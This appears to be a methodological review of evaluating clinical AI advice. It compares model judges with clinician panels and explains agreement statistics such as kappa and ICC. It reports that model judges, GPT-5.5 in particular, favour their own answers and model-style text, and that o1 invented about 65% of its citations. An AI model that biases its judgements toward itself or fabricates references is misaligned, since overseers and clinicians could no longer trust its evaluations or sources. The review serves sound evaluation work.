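Judges that give an overall rating do less well. MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks from Stanford, combines the scores that a jury of several model judges gives each answer. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that this was higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. That doesn't establish that the jury is as good as a clinician. If clinicians agree poorly among themselves, a jury could match their level of agreement by giving middling scores to everything. A later section covers how far clinicians agree and how to measure it.

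A language model grades written answers better when it has a reference answer to compare them with. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three specialists rate answers to 25 patient questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. When GPT-4 was given a reference answer, its ratings correlated at 0.758 with the specialists' average. Judges without a reference did worse. The models in the study are old, and most of the answers came from small models with obvious faults, which makes them easier to grade. The references were GPT-4's own answers, which the specialists had rated the best. A hospital can use this method only if it already has answers it trusts.

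### When a judge replaces the panel

In November 2026, Pakull and colleagues worked out what would change if a hospital replaced its panel with the judge, which a correlation doesn't show. They studied four kinds of German hospital text: summaries of reports, summaries of nursing notes, discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, and for each type of grading chose one that agreed well with the experts.

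| What the judge had to do | Result of replacing the experts |
|---|---|
| Rate a text on a scale | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choose the better of two texts | 41.7% of winners changed |
| Find major or critical errors | 10.2% of errors missed |

The changes in ratings were not random, so they would not largely cancel out, although each may be off by only one step. The judge rated accuracy and concision too high and thoroughness too low. It also favored text written by models. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 66.3%. All the judges showed this bias, including those that had not written any of the summaries, so Pakull and colleagues attribute it to a general preference for the style of language models.

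Relying on a judge without checking it is risky for two other reasons. The judges' ratings on a scale differed most from the experts' on texts where the experts all agreed. Swapping the order of two discharge summaries also changed which one the judges chose in 17% to 34% of cases. Adding detailed rules to the instructions made the ratings on a scale worse for every model.

The study is limited as evidence about clinical advice because all the texts came from one German hospital, none of them answered a doctor's question, and the strongest commercial models were not among the judges. Buckley and colleagues tested commercial judges on five tasks in diagnosis and management. None of the untrained models matched the physicians' agreement on all five, and a judge whose scores were close to the physicians' on one task could be far off on another. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 also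 gave different scores to the same answers when using the same rubric.

Model judges can also be too lenient when grading how models handle uncertainty. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models on cases that lacked a fact needed for a safe answer. In a sample of 50 cases, the stricter of two clinicians rated the model's response as appropriate 52% of the time. Four model judges gave figures 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The difference was less clear when they were compared with the more lenient clinician, so part of it depends on which clinician is used as the standard.

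### Judges on real questions from doctors

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of doctors and models as graders of clinical advice. Its benchmark, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions that American doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based clinical tool. Doctors in the matching specialty compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, two at a time, and OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities they rated. The researchers then gave the three general models the same pairs of answers, with the names removed, and asked them to judge the same five qualities without a rubric.

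Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbours give 0.67. Five qualities give 30 pairs in all, and if no systems tied, the published averages translate as follows.

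| Judge | Average tau with the doctors | Pairs in the same order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Jury of all three | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

Random guessing would score 15 on average. GPT-5.5 did worse, mainly because it favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the doctors had ranked them last on every quality.

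Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the doctors on the best system. But GPT-5.5 and the jury each had an average tau below zero, so each must have ranked a different system first from the doctors on at least one quality. A ranking with the same winner as the doctors' gets at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau cannot be negative.

These figures may make the judges look worse than they are. Tau counts every pair equally, including pairs that the doctors could hardly separate. On accuracy, doctors preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of direct comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%, and rated the rest as equal. A judge that reversed those two would lose a third of a point of tau, even though the doctors' preferences were almost evenly split. The judges also worked with minimal reasoning, and more might have helped. But the doctors clearly had a low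 opinion of GPT-5.5's answers, and GPT-5.5, as a judge, disagreed with them most about those answers.

It is less clear whether judges generally favour their own answers. Four of the five models in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* rated their own answers more highly than judges from other families did. Buckley and colleagues tested three leading models on four tasks and found no systematic sign of this bias. One difference is that their judges had a rubric, which leaves less room for subjective preference. A model can also favour its own answers without recognising them. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will write that in its answer and then, as a judge, mark the statement as accurate.

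Combining several judges into a jury is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because averaging removes errors that the judges make independently but keeps the ones they share. One judge that gives extreme scores can also skew the average. In Feng and colleagues' study, the jury did worse than two of its three members. Pakull and colleagues found no benefit from combining judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining judges improved agreement only a little.

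### From one criterion to a whole answer

The encouraging results above are compatible with the discouraging ones because the former mostly concern single criteria and the latter mostly concern whole answers. If a judge agrees with a doctor on 95.37% of criteria, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the two would agree on every criterion of a ten-criterion rubric for only about 62% of answers. Many of the differences would be trivial, but a mistake on the −8 criterion in the ramipril example would change the answer's score by 36 points.

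A judge can also agree with the doctors on most answers and still miss every harmful one. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain dangerous advice, a judge that never flags any will agree with the doctors 95% of the time. Anyone validating a judge should therefore measure, separately from overall agreement, what share of the harmful answers it caught and how many of its alarms were false.

Even if a model judge and a doctor agree on every criterion, the score may not show whether the doctor would approve of the answer. The rubric may give too few points to an important mistake or omit it entirely, as the first rubric for the 78-year-old woman did. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that experts assess quality more accurately by comparing two answers than by working through a rubric. This may not be true of model judges, since Pakull and colleagues' judges did worst at comparing two texts.

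A judge that often misjudges single answers can still rank models correctly. Random mistakes largely cancel out over 525 questions, and a judge that overrates every model equally leaves their order unchanged. Such a judge is often good enough for a developer checking whether this month's version is better than last month's. It is not good enough for a hospital checking whether fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, because the hospital needs an accurate rate as well as a correct ranking.

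A hospital can still use a judge to decide which answers its clinicians should read first, a role Pakull and colleagues consider suitable. Their best error-finder missed 10% of major and critical errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 18%. If 50 answers contained such errors, it would probably miss between 3 and 9 of them. It also raised many false alarms, which clinicians would have to read and dismiss. The weakest combination of model and instructions found only 13% of the errors. It used MedGemma, the one model trained specially for medicine.

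## Setting up a panel of clinicians

A model judge can sort answers for clinicians to read, but a hospital still has to choose the clinicians and decide what they read and how they grade it. These decisions can change which model scores highest, as they did in Medieval, a large 2026 study by Peikai Chen and colleagues in *Communications Medicine* (abstract reprinted in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*). The team assembled 685 real and simulated cases in 13 specialties and gave each one to seven models. A panel of 27 clinicians, with an average of 25.9 years of service, then gave the 4,795 answers 9,856 ratings, about two per answer. All seven models date from early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

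### Choosing the cases

The 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection would look different in a simulated case, a real record and a doctor's logged question to a tool. A simulated case would state her kidney function and both heart drugs, because they are the point of the case, so it would mostly test the model's knowledge of the potassium risk. Her real record might include spironolactone as one line in a long drug list, which would test whether the model picks it out. A logged question might read "UTI, 78F, eGFR 38, which antibiotic?" and leave out the heart drugs, which would test whether the model's reply includes a question about her other drugs.

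Simulated cases let testers choose what a test covers. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues, 2026) used ten written cases to cover the main diseases that can cause high blood pressure. A random sample of patients might include nobody with the rarer diseases. But ten cases can show only that a model missed a disease once, and are too few to estimate how often it would miss that disease.

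Logged questions, such as those Feng and colleagues took from OpenEvidence, keep doctors' real wording, but they have their own bias because people mostly ask a tool what they expect it to handle. Another option is to ask the graders for questions about their own current patients, as Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) did at an Israeli hospital in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*. The doctor who grades the answer then knows the patient, including details that weren't in the question.

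### What real emergency records add

The study of Boston emergency patients that Adam Rodman discussed with Narang shows what real records can add. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published it in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They selected the 76 patients at random and took text straight from each record at three stages. OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from that text. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

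| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. A written case that supplied all the facts at once could not have shown this. The records were also private, so o1 is unlikely to have seen them in training, but other testers can't check the result on the same patients. The sample is small, and o1's lead over the better physician at triage was nine patients.

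Even these records were partly written by other doctors. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the second-stage text included the emergency doctor's reasoning, and the third-stage text included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan, so by then o1 was partly reading another doctor's diagnosis. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair because they read the same text, but 81.6% is not the rate at which o1 would reach the diagnosis unaided. Rodman told Narang that models are good at combining information that a physician has curated, but not at examining a patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or phoning other people for more information.

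The sample also included only patients admitted to the hospital, so it would leave out anyone the emergency doctors wrongly sent home, and those are some of the most dangerous errors in emergency medicine. Because the cases were already over, the record has no results for tests that the model recommended but nobody ordered. There is also no way to see whether the doctors would have followed the model's advice.

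The researchers point out that emergency decisions are often about whom to treat first and whom to admit, rather than the exact diagnosis. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Brodeur adds that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. The graders could not have caught this error from a list of five diagnoses, because the list does not include suggested tests.

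In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticises the study for not analysing which patients o1 got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English. The criticism is fair, but o1 missed only 25 diagnoses at triage, too few to break down by age and language. A hospital that wants to know whether a model does worse with these groups has to include enough of these patients in its test from the start.

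### Recruiting the graders

Kocaman justifies the use of medical experts partly with a study in which experts answered 82.3% of medical questions correctly, compared with 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4. That argument is weaker now. If a model now outperforms physicians at listing diagnoses, it is fair to ask why physicians should grade it.

Graders can be given information that the model didn't have. In the emergency study, the two graders first read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and independently wrote down the final diagnosis. They could therefore recognise a good list of possible diagnoses even if they could not have produced it at triage. But the same two people set the reference diagnosis and graded the answers, so if they both misread a record, the mistake affected every score for that patient. A hospital can avoid this by giving the two jobs to different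 people.

Treatment advice often has no known outcome to check against, so the graders' experience matters more. Medieval's senior clinicians judged which stage of a medical career an answer resembled. One simulated case was a heart attack that had also damaged the right side of the heart and lowered the patient's blood pressure. Nitroglycerin, a common drug for chest pain, can be dangerous for such a patient because it lowers blood pressure further. DeepSeek-R1 identified the right-sided damage and recommended avoiding the drug, while other models gave only routine reminders. A grader who has supervised many junior doctors is well placed to see how much better DeepSeek-R1's answer is.

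There is also a case for less senior graders. Ben Shitrit and colleagues chose mid-level physicians who treat complex cases every day and have no formal training with language models. These doctors are probably closer to the typical user, so they are good judges of whether an answer is clear and usable. For judging safety, a hospital should prefer graders who have seen the treatment go wrong.

A panel can be drawn from one specialty or several. For *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, 93 experts in weight-loss surgery graded answers to 30 questions in their own field. *Evaluation of performance of generative large language models for stroke care* used a panel of only four: a surgical stroke specialist, two emergency physicians and a general practitioner who manages patients in the long term. A mixed panel is better for advice that several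 kinds of doctor will act on, because a surgeon may not notice that a plan is unworkable after the patient goes home.

Testers should also ask about ties to the product. Kocaman works for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language models, and CLEVER compared models specialised for healthcare with GPT-4o. In the emergency study, both graders co-wrote the paper, and one of them, Rodman, is also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. Hiding the models' names limits what a biased grader can do, but a biased organiser can still choose tasks that suit one product.

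### Hiding which model wrote the answer

Graders can recognise a model from its headings, links, length and recurring phrases even after its name is deleted. Brodeur and colleagues used software to extract the diagnoses from each answer and a language model to spell out the abbreviations, so the graders saw only a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found that 99 had kept their meaning. The other had become a list of tests, and the team corrected it by hand.

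Brodeur and colleagues also checked the blinding by asking the graders to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI. One grader chose "can't tell" for 94.4% of lists. The other did so for 83.6% and guessed correctly for 15.2%, which means about nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right. The researchers call the blinding successful, and for most lists it was, but the second grader apparently recognised the source of about one in seven.

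Reducing answers to a ranked list of diagnoses would make them unsuitable for a safety test. The list has no doses, warnings or advice on when to seek help, so a grader can find few of the errors that might hurt someone. For treatment advice, it is better to remove names and links, give all the answers the same layout and leave the wording alone. Some graders will still recognise some models, so the organisers can ask them to guess the source of each answer, as Brodeur and colleagues did, and then check whether the results change when the answers they recognised are left out.

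The order of the answers should be random for every case, because graders get tired and a mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one. The labels should also change between cases. If "Model B" is the same model throughout, a grader who dislikes its first few answers may mark down the rest.

It's less clear how much blinding changes the ratings. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had five physicians use GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence on five clinical dilemmas each and rate the answers from 1 to 5, knowing which model gave each answer. The same physicians later submitted five new dilemmas each, which researchers put to the models, and rated the answers without knowing their source. The median rating was 4.0 in both stages (p = 0.90).

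This result doesn't show that blinding is unnecessary. The cases and the person using the model both changed between the stages, and either change could have hidden an effect of blinding. The team calculated that, if ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more. The main comparison also pooled the three models, so if knowing the names had raised one model's ratings and lowered another's, the effects could have cancelled out. Blinding takes little effort, and this study is too small to justify dropping it.

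More worryingly, the physicians' satisfaction was almost unrelated to the quality of the references. About 65% of o1's citations did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet this neither lowered o1's ratings nor raised OpenEvidence's. Blinding can't solve this problem, so someone has to look up the references. This takes no clinical judgement, so the senior graders don't need to do it.

### Choosing a scale

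A score's meaning depends on the scale. Medieval's is based on the Dreyfus model, a theory of how people progress from novice to expert. According to the preprint *An interdisciplinary, randomized, single-blind evaluation of state-of-the-art large language models*, a score of about 6 corresponds to a physician six years after qualifying, and a score above 9.5 to a leading expert. These definitions make two graders more likely to mean the same thing by a 6, but they do not apply to other scales. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study of advice on back pain, 8 meant "competent" and 9 "proficient".

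DeepSeek-R1 had the highest adjusted average in Medieval, 6.36 (95% confidence interval 6.03 to 6.69), which the team equates with an early-career physician. But an average can hide dangerous answers, as with rubric scores. The clinicians rated between 3% and 19% of answers as incompetent, depending on the model. The relative difference between models is much larger for this rate than for the averages, and it matters more for safety.

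Researchers need to fix the cut-off for "incompetent" in advance. The preprint counts scores of 4 or less as incompetent, whereas OwnYourAI gives the threshold as below 4. The stroke study took its pass mark of 60 out of 100 from the medical qualifying exam. But an exam mark covers many answers, some good and some bad, and a single answer that scores 60% may not be safe to follow.

Medieval's graders recorded fabrications separately, on a severity scale from 0 to 5. They found 40, in fewer than 1% of the answers. Seventeen were in prenatal diagnosis, where models often misapplied the rules for deciding whether a genetic variant causes disease. The models may have been unusually bad at this, or the graders in that field may have been used to checking each rule. The total of 40 is probably an underestimate, because invented references had little effect on ratings in the Israeli study.

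Combining safety with other qualities in one score is a mistake. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, experts gave one rating for "clinical utility and safety", and 82.2% of ratings were in the top two of five categories. The researchers warn that an answer with the wrong diagnosis could still score well. Adding graders doesn't help if the scale doesn't fully measure safety. The 93 surgical experts rated how closely answers followed guidelines, which the researchers acknowledge did not fully capture safety.

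A combined score can also hide a lack of progress on the most serious errors. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on 18 teaching cases with a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians, but scored far higher than all of them on the quality of its written reasoning. Testers who care about missed emergencies should count those errors separately.

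### What to do when a model refuses

Refusals can decide the result if one product declines many questions. UpToDate Expert AI, a retrieval-based clinical tool, declined 19% of queries in one comparison, according to *General-Purpose LLMs Outperform Specialised Clinical AI Tools, Nature Medicine Study Finds* (2026). Suppose, with invented scores, that a cautious tool declines 19 of 100 questions and averages 7.5 on the rest. A rival answers all 100 and averages 6.8, but it averages 7.2 on the 81 questions that both answered.

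| Rule for refusals | Cautious tool | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Score them as zero | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Compare only questions that both answered | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The first rule rewards a tool for avoiding hard questions. The second treats a refusal as the worst possible answer, although dangerous advice is usually worse than none for a doctor who has other sources. The third compares the answers themselves most fairly, but it leaves out the questions on which the tools differ most. It is probably best to use the third rule, report the refusal rate next to it, and have the panel judge whether each refusal was reasonable. Declining to choose an antibiotic until the doctor has mentioned allergies, for example, is more reasonable than declining to discuss antibiotics at all.

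Any rule for scoring blank responses should apply to physicians as well as models. In the preprint of the emergency study, one physician left two responses blank and o1 left one, and all three blanks scored zero.

### When graders disagree

Two graders should always score an answer independently before they discuss it. Otherwise the more senior or more confident grader may decide the score, and nobody will know that they disagreed. Disagreement was low in Medieval, and the next section covers how to measure it.

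After that, the organisers can average the scores, ask the graders to agree on one, or bring in a third person. Two senior eye doctors scored 20 cases separately for *Evaluating large language models in specialized myopia knowledge and clinical reasoning* and then agreed on a consensus score. Brodeur and colleagues used discussion for the emergency cases and a third physician for several of their other experiments. Discussion works well when one grader has missed a fact, such as the spironolactone in a drug list. A third person is more useful when both graders have seen the same facts and weigh them differently.

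Averaging graders' scores is fine for comparing models but risky for finding dangerous answers. If one grader gives the trimethoprim answer an 8 and another gives it a 3, the average is 5.5, well above Medieval's cut-off, and the second grader's warning is lost. A simple safeguard is to have a third clinician review any answer that at least one grader considers dangerous, whatever its average.

Overlap between graders also needs planning. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, four clinicians reviewed 400 cases. Two of them each read the same 200, and the other two each read the remaining 200. Every case had two opinions, but the pairs had no cases in common. If one pair gave lower marks, it would be hard to tell whether they were stricter or had seen worse answers. Having all four grade a few dozen of the same cases would have helped.

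### Adjusting for lenient graders and long answers

Some graders are more lenient than others. Suppose two models are equally good, and a lenient doctor gives their answers a 7 while a strict one gives them a 5. If the lenient doctor grades 80 of the first model's answers and 20 of the second's, and the strict doctor does the reverse, the first model averages 6.6 and the second 5.4. The easiest way to prevent this is to have each grader mark every model's answer to a given case, so that a grader's leniency raises all the models' scores equally.

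If that isn't possible, a mixed-effects model, which Medieval's team used, can estimate the adjustment. In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + model + case + grader + (effect of length × length) + chance.

The "grader" term measures how far a grader's marks tend to be above or below other graders' marks for the same answers. The "case" term measures how much harder or easier a case is than the others. The "model" term estimates how good the model is after accounting for both.

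In Medieval, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest raw scores, but DeepSeek-R1 had the highest after adjustment. Lenient graders probably do not explain this change in ranking. The 9,856 ratings divide exactly into 1,408 for each of the seven models, as they would if everyone who graded a case marked all seven answers. In that design, a lenient grader or an easy case would not favour any one model, so the change must come mainly from something that differed between the models' answers. The preprint names response length as one such factor.

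The length of answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose that graders give 0.2 points more for every extra 100 words. Model A averages 700 words and scores 6.5, while model B averages 400 words and scores 6.2. If both averaged 550 words, A's estimated score would be 6.2 and B's would be 6.5.

Whether a hospital should use the adjusted score depends on why graders liked the longer answers. The adjustment removes a bias if they were merely impressed by length, but it removes part of what made the answers good if the extra words included the advice on when to seek help. Doctors will also read the answers at the length the model writes them, so the raw score is closer to what they will get. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the lowest rate of incompetent answers, at 2.7%, so a hospital could reasonably have preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

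Adjusting for graders' strictness can't make comparisons between specialties reliable. With 27 clinicians for 13 specialties, Medieval had only about two in each. OwnYourAI reports higher rates of incompetent answers in intensive care, neonatology and paediatric surgery. The models may be worse in those fields, but if the same two people graded nearly all the answers in a field, readers can't tell from the data whether the answers were weak or the graders were strict. A hospital that plans to allow a model in some departments and not others would need more graders in each, or would need graders from several departments to mark some of the same cases.

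## How far clinicians agree on the same answer

Researchers can use any of half a dozen statistics to measure how far doctors agree when they grade the same answer, and the same set of grades can show excellent agreement on one statistic and poor agreement on another. Published figures for clinical panels range from 0.09 to 0.99. Much of that range comes from the choice of statistic, the tolerance for small differences and the number of graders averaged, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean that the doctors disagreed more.

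### Two graders and a rare harm

Suppose two doctors each read 1,000 answers and flag any they consider harmful. Each flags 40 answers, but only 10 of these are the same.

| | Second doctor flags | Second doctor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor flags | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| First doctor passes | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which both graders gave the same verdict, here (10 + 930) / 1,000 = 94%. Two doctors who each flagged 40 answers at random would still agree on about 92%, because both would pass nearly everything.

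Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the example, p_e = 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, so kappa is only 0.22.

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh, since it can be low when nearly all the answers fall into one category, even if the graders seldom disagree. The prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%, which gives 2p_o − 1 = 0.88. This is just the 94% on a different scale, so it adds no information. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* used Gwet's AC1 because its ratings were lopsided. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.94 here.

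For a safety test, the most useful figure is how often doctors agree on which answers to flag. Of the 40 answers that one doctor flagged, the other also flagged 10, or 25%.

Suppose two doctors review the same 1,000 answers and each flags 40 as harmful, but only 10 answers are flagged by both. Each doctor would report a harm rate of 4%. The true rate could be much lower or much higher, though a hospital might take the second report as confirmation of the first. If all the unshared flags were false alarms, about 10 answers were harmful. If every flag was right and the doctors missed harmful answers independently, the best estimate is 40 × 40 / 10 = 160 harmful answers, more than half of which both doctors missed. To find out which estimate is closer, someone has to reread the 60 answers that only one doctor flagged.

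The 2026 *Nature Medicine* comparison of clinical tools reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.86 for harm. If its graders marked harm only as present or absent, that equals 93% raw agreement. Two doctors would get the same result if each flagged 3.5% of the answers and they never flagged the same one. The figure is good evidence that the graders considered most answers harmless, but it doesn't show that they could agree on which ones were harmful.

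A perfect kappa can be just as hard to interpret. Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, had two surgeons check 120 answers about complications of removing wisdom teeth. Both flagged the same single answer as potentially harmful, so kappa was 1.0. If only one surgeon had flagged it, kappa would have been 0. Both surgeons also judged that all 120 answers recognised the complication, which left kappa undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero. Karaca and colleagues warn against reading much into either result.

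### Grades on a scale

Most panels use a scale with several steps, on which a 3 and a 4 are closer to agreement than a 1 and a 4. Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical grades, researchers usually square the differences, so a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. "Chance" means the disagreement they would see if the same grades were assigned to the answers at random. Alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skipped some answers. Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights also squares the differences and adjusts for chance, but it compares graders in pairs.

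In the *Nature Medicine* comparison, whose graders used a four-point scale according to Feng and colleagues, between 89% and 95% of ratings were within one point of each other. But alpha for individual items was only 0.10 to 0.20, which means the disagreement was 80% to 90% of what chance would produce. One doctor's grade was therefore a poor guide to which answers another would prefer. The most likely explanation is that most answers got similar grades. For example, if two doctors each gave half the answers a 3 and half a 4, and their choices were unrelated, they would never be more than one point apart, yet alpha would be about 0.

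Feng and colleagues report both percentage agreement and weighted kappa for Real-POCQi. Their doctors compared two answers on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the researchers counted two doctors as agreeing if their ratings were no more than one step apart. By that definition, agreement was between 74.1% and 76.9%. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities rated.

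If two doctors chose at random, each picking "about equal" 45% of the time, each "somewhat better" option 20% of the time and each "much better" option 7.5% of the time, they would be within one step of each other 71% of the time. The real proportions probably differ, but the doctors did rate about 45% of the pairs from Gemini and Claude as equal for accuracy.

The kappas are also imprecise, because few doctors can have judged the same two answers. Real-POCQi has 1,156 comparisons spread across 620 questions and six possible pairs of systems.

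On the fifth quality, verifiability, kappa was only 0.09. The researchers showed about two-thirds of the doctors the answers without citations but still asked them which answer was easier to verify. The low agreement may therefore reflect the test's design more than the doctors' judgment. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool's claims are easy to check should show its graders the references.

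For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance among the three doctors who rated each possible action. The doctors used a nine-point scale, and their ratings counted as concordant if the highest and lowest were no more than two points apart. In 84% of cases, all three ratings were within one point of each other. These figures cover actions that the panel considered appropriate or inappropriate, and apparently leave out those it rated as uncertain, where disagreement is most likely.

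A rating of 7 means that leaving out the action could cause mild harm, 8 means moderate harm and 9 means severe harm. Because the tolerance is two points, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant, even though one doctor expects mild harm and another severe harm. The 95.5% is therefore strong evidence that the doctors agreed on what should be done, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful it would be to omit it.

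Agreement looks much lower when researchers require identical grades. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians use the ten-item OMNI rubric. Graders rate statements about the output, such as that it is accurate or safe, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Across four kinds of task, pairs of graders chose the same option between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. When the researchers merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

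Cornelisse and colleagues rightly conclude that a substantial part of the variation was in the strength of opinions rather than their direction. Still, between a fifth and two-fifths of the paired ratings conflicted on whether the output was acceptable or whether the item applied.

The next table compares these figures with what graders would achieve if they ignored the answers and picked every option equally often.

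| Test | What counts as agreement | Reported | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Three ratings within two points, out of nine | 95.5% | 19% |
| *Nature Medicine* comparison | Ratings within one point, out of four | 89–95% | 63% |
| Real-POCQi | Two ratings within one step, out of five | 74–77% | 52% |
| OMNI, original options | Same option, out of four plus "not applicable" | 31–53% | 20% |
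| OMNI, merged options | Both agree, both disagree or both "not applicable" | 59–80% | 36% |

Real graders don't use all the options equally, so the true chance levels are probably higher. Even so, the table shows that the "reported" column isn't a fair way to rank these panels, because agreement was far easier to reach for the *Nature Medicine* graders than for the OMNI graders.

### The average of several graders

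The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between graders + remaining variation).

"Variation between graders" covers general strictness, and "remaining variation" covers everything else, such as one doctor's particular dislike of one answer.

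An ICC can describe either one grader's scores or the average of several graders' scores, and the second is always higher if the graders agree at all, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the ICC for one grader, the ICC for the average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.30, the average score has an ICC of 0.46 for two graders, 0.68 for five and 0.81 for ten. The ICC rises as more scores are averaged, even though the individual doctors agree with each other no better.

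*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* reports how closely five clinicians agreed when rating answers about rheumatic diseases. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.109 for a single clinician's rating and 0.379 for the average of all five. By the formula that relates these two values, the researchers would have needed to average ratings from 33 clinicians to reach 0.80.

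Many studies report an ICC only for the graders' average score. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, had two junior and two senior laboratory doctors grade the models' interpretations of 100 blood counts, and calculated ICCs for each pair's average score. Karaca and colleagues did the same for their two surgeons. Reversing the formula for averaged scores gives the ICC for one grader.

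| What the doctors graded | Graders averaged | Reported ICC | ICC for one grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on connective tissue disease | 5 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Clarity of GPT-5 on blood counts, junior pair | 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Safety of Grok 4 on blood counts, senior pair | 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Quality of answers on wisdom teeth | 2 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.82–0.87 |

The figure reported for two doctors applies if the hospital will average two doctors' scores for every answer. If one doctor will read each answer and decide whether it is safe, only the last column applies.

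Verbal labels make this worse. Ye and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more "excellent". When the ICC for one grader is 0.60, which they would call "good", the ICC for the average of two graders is 0.75. Feng and colleagues describe weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 as "moderate to high". Quadratic-weighted kappa is usually close to the ICC, and Ye and colleagues would call an ICC below 0.40 "poor".

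Medieval's reliability figure needs the most caution. The abstract reprinted by OwnYourAI reports ICCs above 0.9 for the 9,856 ratings but doesn't specify whether they describe single ratings, the average of the roughly two ratings each answer received, or each model's average score. If they describe the average of two ratings, the ICC for a single rating would be at least 0.82, which would be remarkably high for a general quality scale used in 13 specialties. OwnYourAI labels the figure "Model Level", which suggests that it describes each model's average score.

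An ICC for the models' average ratings would be much less impressive. Each model received 1,408 ratings, and the average of that many ratings can have an ICC of 0.9 even if the ICC for a single rating is about 0.006. It would show that the panel could reliably tell the seven models apart on average, but not that two clinicians agreed on which answers were incompetent. Medieval's figure is therefore not good evidence that disagreement over individual answers was low.

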